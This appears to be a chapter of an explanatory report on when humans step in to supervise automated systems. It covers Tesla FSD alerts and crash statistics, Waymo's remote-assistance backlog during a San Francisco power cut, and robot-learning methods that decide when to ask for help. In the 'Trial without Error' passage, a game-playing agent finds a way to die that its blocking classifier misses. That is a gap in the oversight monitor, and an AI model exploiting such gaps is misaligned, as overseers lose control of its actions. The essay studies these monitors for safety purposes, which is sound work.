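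A good threshold is hard to choose because most glare hides nothing dangerous. If one episode of glare in 1,000 hides a car that the driver needs to avoid, even a perfect glare detector will give 999 seemingly needless warnings for each useful one. By the threshold rule from the first section, warning every time is worthwhile if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a needless warning, which it may well be if the miss could kill someone. But drivers who have heard hundreds of apparently needless warnings may stop responding, and then the warnings prevent fewer crashes.

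In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. The change may annoy drivers less and preserve their trust in other warnings, but the drivers who most need the alert are those not looking at the screen, and they will miss a silent message.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks how Tesla reduced false detections that made the car brake in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. NHTSA sent the letter on 2 July 2026. The same day, it closed a separate evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). False detections may therefore have been less dangerous than they seemed, at least in those cars, which would be a reason to accept more of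 them in exchange for fewer misses.

Drivers also use what they hear about the system to decide how much to rely on the absence of a warning. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, and asks whether each one implies that the system can do more than it can. In one, Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to watch more closely in fog when no warning appears.

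### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla's main reply to its critics is that people crash less often with its software than without it. In November 2025, the company reported about five million miles between major collisions with FSD (Supervised) in use in North America, roughly seven times the US average of about 700,000. Crash rates are a sensible measure because they reflect both the system's failures and the driver's failures to catch them, but a fair comparison is hard to find.

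Crash rates can be compared fairly only if they count the same kinds of crashes. In its Autopilot review, NHTSA found that Tesla largely received data only for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and could miss even severe ones if the car had no mobile connection or the crash damaged its antenna. Only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States involve an airbag deployment, so comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would make Tesla look about 5.6 times safer (1/0.18) even if there were no real difference.

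Differences in road type can also distort the comparison. Suppose everyone, with or without assistance, crashes once every four million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on motorways, drivers using it will go about 3.1 million miles between crashes. An average driver who does 30% of their miles on motorways will go about 1.3 million. The system will appear 2.4 times safer even though it has no effect.

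Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and their owners may differ from other drivers. Comparing assisted Teslas with manually driven ones removes much of this problem, but drivers still choose when to use the system. They may switch it off in heavy rain or take over when a junction looks difficult, which moves the riskiest miles into the manual group.

When a driver takes over shortly before a crash, it is also unclear whether the crash should count as assisted. In its published method, Tesla has counted a crash as assisted if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA asks in its letter about the last 15 seconds. If the system gets into trouble and the driver takes over eight seconds before crashing, Tesla would count the crash as manual under its method.

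NHTSA has also asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. This would give the regulator a better denominator for calculating crash rates, but the request breaks down the miles by vehicle model, not by type of road. Outsiders have even less information. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) reported on newly identified deaths and noted that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from them.

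Tesla could run a much better test than any of these comparisons. When it releases a major update, it could choose at random which cars get it first and compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not the system was on. If its roughly 500,000 subscribers each drove 1,000 miles a month and averaged one major collision every five million miles, each half of the fleet would have about 50 such collisions a month. An update that halved the rate would produce a clear difference within a month or two. But drivers take time to grow complacent, so Tesla would have to keep the groups separate for longer to find out whether the benefit lasts.

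## When many vehicles ask for help at once: Waymo's remote assistance

A Tesla owner supervises one car, but a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel. When its software is uncertain, it can send a question to a helper in an office, who also answers questions from many other cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 helpers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026. This works as long as the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused many of them to send the same question at once, and some stopped at intersections while they waited for an answer.

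### Advice instead of remote driving

In *remote assistance*, a person answers a question from the car, which keeps control throughout. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. If roadworkers have set out cones in an odd pattern, for example, the car may ask which lane the cones close. The helper can watch the car's outside cameras, rewind the video and look at a 3D picture of what the software has detected. In harder cases, the helper can propose a path, which the car can reject.

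In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes from a distance, so connection delays matter much more than in remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 for those abroad, which is short enough for answering a vehicle's question about traffic cones.

Companies differ in how much remote driving they allow. Aurora's driverless trucks do not accept any, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of several company letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Tesla says in its letter that its helpers may drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

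A helper who gives advice has not taken over, but bad advice can still do harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a helper.

For remote assistance, the event to forecast is the car's request for help. According to Waymo's letter, a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed, and it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. Most requests are therefore false alarms in a sense, but each takes only a few seconds of a helper's time. Under the threshold rule from the first section, that small loss of time justifies a request at the slightest doubt. When every helper is busy, however, a needless request also delays the cars behind it in the queue, so the threshold should rise.

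### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and that the checks had worked in smaller outages.

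Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission gives the fullest account. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 PM, requests rose far above their usual level and helpers took longer to answer. Cars that had asked for confirmation waited for it, some at the intersection. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. Service resumed in most areas the next day.

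Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set shortly before 5 PM, so darkness may have made the intersections harder to judge, but heavier traffic or a growing number of failed signals could also explain the surge.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. (It also writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that number must refer to stops.)

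Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, at least three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long wait. But a few stopped cars can block a street. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

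Some robotaxis also blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that helpers may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they treat each car as independent.

The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), although Waymo blames the backlog of requests. A lost connection and a backlog call for different safeguards. Waymo says a car that loses contact with its helpers can find a place to pull over, a kind of minimum risk manoeuvre, but some of the cars waiting in the queue stayed where they were. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if a helper doesn't respond, whatever the reason, for example by pulling off the motorway.

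Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems mostly right, though the software included the rule that a car should wait for an answer, however long the queue.

### How many cars per helper?

Waymo's figures for February 2026 work out to about 43 cars per helper. This ratio overstates the workload because the whole fleet is never on the road at once. On average, people play a small part in each ride. Waymo also reported more than 400,000 rides a week, and seventy helpers on duty around the clock provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, or at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

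We can't tell from this how often the cars ask for help. Markey asked seven companies, and all of them refused to answer. Waymo treats its ratio of helpers to vehicles as confidential, and its representatives declined to give it at a San Francisco hearing in March 2026. About half of its helpers work in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan.

Waymo says it plans staffing by tracking requests by city and time of day and combining that data with the trips and mileage it expects. This should work well for an ordinary Saturday in December, but such records contain few examples of a power cut across a third of a city.

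### Eight helpers or 200

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours and each answer takes one minute. The 500 requests an hour take 500 minutes to answer, so about eight helpers are busy on average (500/60 ≈ 8.3). Because requests arrive at random, the company needs extra helpers for busy moments. With 15 on duty, Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, gives a chance of about 3% that a car finds all of them busy.

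Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask every five minutes. That is 12,000 requests an hour, and answering them without delay would take 200 helpers. The 15 on duty can answer only 15 requests a minute, while about 200 arrive. The queue stops growing only when most of the fleet is in it, because a stopped car sends no new requests:

| Helpers on duty | Cars driving | Cars getting an answer | Cars waiting | Wait per request |
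| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 60 | 15 | 925 | 62 minutes |
| 30 | 120 | 30 | 850 | 28 minutes |
| 200 | 800 | 200 | 0 | None |

With 15 helpers, each car waits about an hour for every four minutes of driving. Adding another 15 would still leave most of the fleet stopped. The real power cut was milder, since cars made most crossings without a long stop.

Reducing the number of requests works much better. If a software change let the cars handle 19 out of 20 of these questions themselves, the company would need ten helpers instead of 200. The company could also take cars off the road, since 15 helpers can support 75 cars that each ask every five minutes. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more helpers or moves requests to another centre.

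### When every car's forecast is right and the fleet's is wrong

Suppose that power cuts like the one in the example take up 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. In a normal minute, a car asks for help with a probability of 1/120, or 0.83%. During a power cut, the probability is 1/5, or 20%. The average over the year is

0.999 × 0.83% + 0.001 × 20% ≈ 0.85%.

A predictor that gives every car a 0.85% probability of requesting help in every minute is therefore perfectly calibrated. Its forecasts for 1,000 cars add up to 8.5 requests a minute, which is the correct average for the fleet.

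The mistake is to assume that the cars ask independently. If they did, the number of requests per minute would have a standard deviation of about 2.9, and a minute with 200 requests would essentially never happen. In the example, such demand lasts for nine hours every year. For n cars that each ask with probability p, and a correlation of ρ between the requests of any two cars,

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

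Here ρ is only about 0.004, too small to notice by comparing two cars. But with 1,000 cars, the term in square brackets is about 5.3, which raises the standard deviation from 2.9 to 6.7. Even the higher figure understates the problem, because demand jumps from about eight requests a minute to 200 rather than varying smoothly.

With ten cars, the term in brackets is only 1.04, and even in a power cut two helpers would be enough on average. A company can therefore run a small fleet for years without learning that its cars' requests are correlated. This may partly explain why Waymo's confirmation checks caused so much more trouble in December 2025 than in its early days.

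A better predictor would account for the power cut, giving 0.83% in normal minutes and 20% during the cut. It would help only if it received data about the cut early enough. In San Francisco, the first traffic signals were dark five hours before the backlog formed, but a forecast based only on the number of requests would have shown little until 5 PM.

### What Waymo changed, and later stoppages

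Waymo's filing describes two fixes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example, an alert set at 25 requests in one minute would go off by chance about once a year, and a full surge would trigger it within about eight seconds. The alert can't predict a surge, but it would give the company much more time to react. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context. This should help more than the alert, because the cars then ask for help less often.

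Both fixes are for dark traffic lights, but other problems can also affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco, some until their batteries ran out (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

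Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a system malfunction left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China. If the fault was in the operator's own systems, maps of power cuts or floods would not have predicted it. It isn't clear whether a shortage of helpers made any of these three stoppages worse.

### What regulators ask about remote helpers

After the power cut, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman wanted companies to prove that they could handle an earthquake (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026)). Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking needed to address.

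According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), California requires companies to train their remote assistants and tell the DMV who they are. Assistants need a driving licence, which can be foreign. Since July, staff who can see what is happening around the car must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. That limit would have applied to the 53-minute call, but it doesn't apply to requests from the cars.

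Companies must also report each *immobilization*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. They must state how long the car stood there, whether it blocked emergency vehicles and whether several of their cars were immobilized at once. The last item should help the DMV spot shared causes. However, more than 96% of the long stops in December would not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The Public Utilities Commission's two-minute measure does include them, but Waymo normally treats those figures as confidential and initially withheld the December ones too.

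The DMV can now order a company to run fewer cars in a particular area, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the company's permit. Such an order could limit the damage from a shared failure even if nobody can predict its cause.

No federal standard covers remote assistance. On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote operations. According to Streetsblog USA, the agency warned in July of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and then said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles.

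California requires companies that use remote drivers to describe how they ensure people are available. The Assembly's paper mentions no such requirement for remote assistants, and no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. A regulator could ask each company how long its cars would wait, and what they would do while waiting, if all its cars in a city requested help within the same ten minutes.

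## Robots that learn when to hand over: from imitating a human blocker to calibrated requests

Waymo's engineers decided in advance that a car should sometimes ask for help at a dark traffic light. A robot can also learn when to ask from a record of the times people stepped in. Most of this research uses robot arms, which can repeat a task hundreds of times and usually do little damage when they make mistakes, but an early experiment used video games.

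### A person who blocks, and a classifier that takes over

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using rewards and penalties. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether a program could learn this way without ever making certain errors. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

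For about four and a half hours, a person watched the slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect. Each time, the person substituted a safe action and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier to imitate the blocks, setting its threshold low so that it would rarely miss a catastrophic action. The classifier replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

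In Pong and Space Invaders, the program caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 50, but did not stop. Dying at the right moment in Road Runner lets a player repeat part of the first level, which can earn more points than the harder second level, so the program gained from any death that the classifier failed to recognise. After 16 million frames, it found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen that an earlier version of the classifier missed. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

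Penalties without blocking were not enough. Even after mastering Pong, the program tried to enter the forbidden zone about once every hundred games. These attempts became much rarer when the researchers switched off further learning, which suggests that the program had been forgetting the penalty once it stopped going there. The classifier therefore had to stay on permanently.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out the human labour:

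human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. After the program had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from that program would have taken about 110 days, because a safer program yields fewer examples per hour of watching.

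The games made the person's job unusually easy. The researchers chose only catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent, and the person saw each action before it happened, so the classifier could learn to recognise danger with little need to anticipate it.

### Who decides when to intervene

Many robot arms learn by imitation. A person demonstrates the task, and the robot learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing its next action. Small errors can lead the robot into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger errors. A method called DAgger counters this by collecting an expert's actions in the situations the robot gets into.

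*UniIntervene++* (2026) explains that later methods differ in who decides when the expert acts. In *human-gated* learning, such as HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over at will. In *robot-gated* learning, such as ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help when a situation seems unfamiliar or risky. Human-gated learning produces records much like the driver records in earlier sections, including takeovers made out of caution. Robot-gated learning frees the person from watching, but the robot won't request help if it is wrongly confident that it can handle the situation.

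Training also has to discourage the robot from asking all the time. Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, trained a simulated navigation robot with a penalty for each request. On its own, the robot reached its goal in 52% of trips. With a moderate penalty, a simulated expert chose 30% of the actions and success rose to 91%. Doubling the penalty reduced the expert's share to 13% and success to 62%. When a real person helped in an unfamiliar virtual building, success rose from 7% to 93%, although that test seems to have had only 14 trips.

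### A monitor that simulates the next few steps

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, built a robot-gated system that learns from human-gated data. It works as follows:

1. A neural network compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a short list of numbers, the *state*.
2. A second network predicts the next state from the current one and the robot's action. The policy then chooses an action for the predicted state, and so on for ten steps. The prediction has a random element, so the monitor generates 200 possible futures.
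3. The monitor measures how far the predicted states are from the nearest states in the human demonstrations. If the average distance is above a threshold, it asks a person to watch.
4. If the states look familiar, a classifier estimates whether they lead to failure. Its examples of failure are the moments just before people intervened in the past. The monitor asks for help if it flags five of the last ten states, which filters out brief false alarms.
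5. The person watches and intervenes if necessary. The researchers add the new data and retrain all the networks before the next round.

The robot never has to fail for the classifier to learn, because a person steps in first. This requires a first round in which a person watches everything. ThriftyDAgger instead learns its estimate of risk partly from runs that go wrong.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that robot and person completed together, with a similar number of interventions for each method:

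| Task | Monitor, round 2 | Monitor, round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5 | 100.0 | 88.1 |
| Threading (simulated) | 93.2 | 98.7 | 77.5 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 83.5 | 92.5 | 57.5 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 80.0 | 82.9 | 70.0 |

The monitor was less good at matching the person's judgement moment by moment. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the time that both the monitor and a person marked as failing by the time that at least one of them did. The result was between 0.21 and 0.32, better than any rival method. If both mark equally long stretches, a value of 0.3 means that slightly less than half of each stretch overlaps. That may be enough for a system that only asks somebody to watch, since a slightly early warning is still useful even though it lowers the overlap.

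Only one person supervised each task. The classifier may therefore have learned that person's habits, as a predictor trained on Porsche's commuters would.

### Requests that adapt to the robot's skill

Robot-gated methods often train several copies of the policy and ask for help when the copies' actions differ by more than a fixed amount. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows this failing in a driving simulator. The copies' actions differed little when the car in front suddenly turned and the expert wanted to intervene. Later, they differed enough to trigger a request on a curve that the policy could already handle.

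The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) learns a score for each combination of situation and action. The target score is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the robot's current action if the two clearly differ. As the robot improves, fewer of its actions have a target of +1, so the scores fall. Training also passes high scores back to the moments that lead up to them, which allows the robot to ask for help before it makes a mistake. Without this step, the success rate in the driving test fell from 82% to 57%.

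The robot asks the expert to take over when its score would rank in the top 5% of scores from its own past driving, and it regains control once its action is close to the expert's. Some moments will always score in the top 5%, so even a robot that had mastered the task would probably still ask occasionally, though each handover would be brief.

After 2,000 steps with the expert involved, the AIM policy succeeded 82% of the time when driving alone, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. In a simple maze of rooms, AIM reached 63% with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

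Human-gated methods reached only 61% to 62% in the driving test, but this comparison counts watching as no less work than driving. HG-DAgger's expert watched 2,000 steps and acted in about 900 of them, whereas AIM's expert acted in about 1,900. If somebody has to watch the robot anyway, they act less often with HG-DAgger. The expert was also a neural network that could take control instantly, while the drivers in the takeover-time studies often needed several seconds.

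### What it means when nobody steps in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, leave the decision to the person but model how the person makes it. Someone supervising a real arm usually has to step in before seeing its next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do. In simplified form,

P(intervention) = Φ(A − B − c),

where A is the value of the person's own action, B is the value of what they expect from the robot, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which converts the result into a probability. For a simulated moon lander, the researchers set c to 3. A person whose own action is better by 2 then intervenes with a probability of Φ(−1), or 16%. If it is better by 4, the probability is 84%.

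Under this model, the absence of an intervention is also informative, because it suggests that the robot's action was nearly as good as the person's. MILE trains the policy on moments both with and without interventions. This works only if the person is paying attention, since the formula would count a failure to intervene as approval even if the person was looking at a phone.

In a test with a real robot arm, MILE was used to teach the robot to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. The robot's initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, was poor, but it reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised runs each, while other imitation methods improved little. MILE also did well in simulation, but it had an advantage there because the simulated people used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene. A study with ten real people is better evidence for the formula.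 They were in control roughly 30% to 40% of the time, and MILE predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network did, and better than always predicting no intervention.

### Handing control back

A robot that asks for help also has to decide when to resume. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates both decisions for a two-armed robot. The robot's policy plans 100 actions at a time, a little over three seconds of movement. Several times a second, a monitor looks up similar-looking moments in the training runs and compares the planned actions with those recorded at those moments. It rejects the plan if the camera images match too poorly or the actions differ too much. Control passes to the person after two rejections in a row and returns to the robot after two acceptances in a row.

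The thresholds come from six successful demonstrations that the researchers kept out of training. Each threshold for handing over marks the worst 5% of scores in those demonstrations, and each threshold for taking control back marks the worst 30%. The robot therefore needs a better match to resume than to continue, which helps stop control from switching back and forth.

The main test covered seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box. The success rates are for the robot working alone, and the times are averages per task:

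| Training data | Success | Extra time the person controlled the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | None |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Two rounds of corrections, person decides when | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Two rounds of corrections, AutoIntervene decides when | 80.0% | 123 s |

Tang and Zhi think people tend to keep control too long after fixing a problem, which fills the training data with movements the robot already handles. Manual switching was better on two of the seven tasks, by one run in 25. The times exclude waiting, and an operator who must be ready to take over within a second can't do much else.

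In ten ordinary runs of a lid-opening task, AutoIntervene never interrupted unnecessarily, while an older method based on novelty did so in nine. With so few runs, this result is still compatible with AutoIntervene interrupting unnecessarily in up to about 26% of runs.

### When past interventions go out of date

Suppose that in its first thousand runs, a robot needs help 80 times because it drops a cup and 20 times because it jams a drawer. Retraining fixes 95% of the drops but none of the jams. In the next thousand runs, it needs help four times with cups and 20 times with drawers. A monitor trained only on the first thousand runs has learned mostly from dropped cups, although five out of six problems now involve drawers.

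One remedy is to use only recent interventions, but there are now 24 instead of 100, and the number shrinks as the robot improves. In a robot-gated system, most of the new examples also come from moments the monitor flagged. If the monitor misses a kind of mistake and nobody is watching, no one intervenes and the monitor gets no example to learn from. Engineers could limit this by having a person watch a random sample of runs from start to finish. As with takeovers in cars, the record also doesn't show which requests were unnecessary.

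A fixed threshold also becomes out of date when the robot's policy changes. A score of 0.6 may have indicated a serious risk under the old policy and little risk under the new one, or the reverse. AutoIntervene recalculates its thresholds after each round, but always from the same six demonstrations. These show people doing the task well, so they may not include the situations the updated robot gets into.

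*UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, trains a second program alongside the robot's policy, so the program can adapt as the policy changes. It decides when to intervene, makes the correction and returns control. A person remains only as a safety backup and, much like the Uber operator, rarely has anything to do.

### Conformal prediction

None of these methods lets a user set a limit on how often the robot may be wrong. Conformal prediction does. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that use a language model to plan. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which. In their system, KnowNo, the model lists four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. Those probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo adjusts for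 them:

1. The researchers collect N example cases and label the correct option in each.
2. They give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. A high score means the model did badly.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. This is the *quantile*, q.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
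5. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. If more than one survives, it asks a person to choose.

With 19 cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 18th score is 0.7. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the robot keeps both and asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.1, the robot keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead with it.

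The guarantee is

P(the correct option survives) ≥ 1 − ε.

This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, and if it is, the correct option is kept. This holds even for a poor model. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, KnowNo still met its 85% target but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

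In a kitchen test with that better model, the robot ended up with a correct plan in 87% of trials. It completed the task in only 76%, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The guarantee covers the choice of option and assumes that the person answers correctly. With a simpler method, which added up the model's raw probabilities, the robot needed help in 81% of trials to get the same share of plans right.

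The guarantee also holds only on average. If three-quarters of cases are easy, a robot could meet an 85% target by choosing correctly in 95% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones. The guarantee applies only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, so a robot that moves from a kitchen to a workshop loses it, and the method gives no warning when this happens.

### Many decisions in a row

Most tasks involve several decisions, and errors add up, as with the repeated nose-down commands on the 737 MAX. If each of ten independent decisions has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. But a robot's decisions are not independent, because each action changes what the robot faces next. Individual decisions recorded from one robot's runs may therefore not resemble those that another robot, or the same robot after an update, will have to make.

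KnowNo solves this by treating the whole task as one case. The task's score is 1 minus the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option at any step. KnowNo calculates q from these scores and applies the same cut-off at every step. If the cut-off is low enough to keep the correct option at the step where its probability is lowest, it also keeps the correct option at every other step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

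This makes the robot ask for help more often. In a test where an arm sorted three food items with a target of 75%, it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. It also makes calibration cases slower to collect. A car that makes a decision every second collects 3,600 cases an hour if each decision is a case, but may collect only two or three if each case is a whole trip.

### Calibrated requests in 2026

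KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever option it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system draws ten possible movements from the robot's policy, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then assigns probabilities to the outcomes and to "none of the above", and conformal prediction determines which of these options to keep. If one outcome remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and show it what to do.

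A question takes much less effort than a physical correction, so separating the two saves work. Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 cases with a target of 85%. When the robot placed a cup in the correct bin, people intervened for 6% of the steps on average, compared with 10% under HG-DAgger and 16% under a robot-gated method based on disagreement between copies of the policy. For inserting a block, the shares were 5%, 6% and 26%. These figures count each question as a single step, which may understate the interruption. The researchers recalibrate after the robot learns from the corrections, because its movements change.

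Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a related method that limits the share of tasks that fail. Before acting, their robot looks up similar demonstrations and estimates how far its action is from an expert's. It asks for help if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The researchers test each candidate threshold on a set of calibration tasks and count the failures. They keep a candidate only if it would be very unlikely to produce so few failures if its true failure rate were the maximum acceptable one. Of the candidates that remain, they choose the one with which the robot asks for help least often. With 200 tasks, ten candidates, a limit of 20% failures and 95% confidence, a threshold passes only if at most 25 tasks fail.

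The robot met its target in 11 of 12 simulated settings, but the targets were modest, at only 35% or 40% for the longest tasks. The robot asked at 14% to 66% of decision points, depending on the setting. With one of the three models, it asked about half the time, which raised average success from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often at random moments raised it only to 65.5%, so most of the gain came from the timing of the requests.

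Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues add the expert's corrections to the robot's memory after each round. They note that the robot then looks up different examples, so the old threshold may no longer meet the target even though the model hasn't changed. They therefore recalibrate with fresh tasks every round. In their tests, the robot succeeded more often and made fewer requests as the rounds went on.

### Why a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 cases

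Targets of 75% or 85% are fine for sorting toy food but not for driving. The number of calibration cases sets a limit on how strict the target can be. In step 3 of conformal prediction, the position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, can't be greater than N, because there are only N scores. For a 99.9% guarantee, ε is 0.001, so

(N + 1) × 0.999 ≤ N, which rearranges to N ≥ 999.

With 999 cases, the position is 999, which is the highest score. With 998 cases, it is 998.001, which rounds up to 999, but there are only 998 scores. The robot could then keep its guarantee only by retaining every option and asking every time. By the same calculation, a 90% guarantee needs at least nine cases and a 99% guarantee at least 99.

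With the minimum of 999 cases, the single worst case determines the cut-off, so one mislabelled example could make the robot ask almost constantly. The 99.9% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 999 cases, there is a 37% chance (0.999⁹⁹⁹) that their set gives a true rate below 99.9%. To be 95% confident of reaching 99.9%, they need about 3,000 cases, the same number as for a takeover time limit that at most one driver in a thousand exceeds.

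Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 cases with several steps each. At that rate, 999 cases would take about ten hours and 3,000 would take about 30. If the robot's own behaviour affects which situations arise, the engineers would have to collect new cases after every update. A robot that learned from its corrections each week could then need 30 hours of labelling a week to keep its guarantee.

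## Software agents that predict when their user will step in: CowCorpus and coding agents

Collecting enough labelled cases to calibrate a robot can take days. Software agents produce labels in ordinary use, because the program can log every approval, refusal and interruption. Researchers have used these records to try to predict when a web agent's user will step in, but have had little success so far. Coding agents have many more users, but they approve nearly every request. In a test by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, people also approved most of the dangerous requests, so an agent that learned to predict their approvals would allow the same actions.

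### Four hundred web tasks

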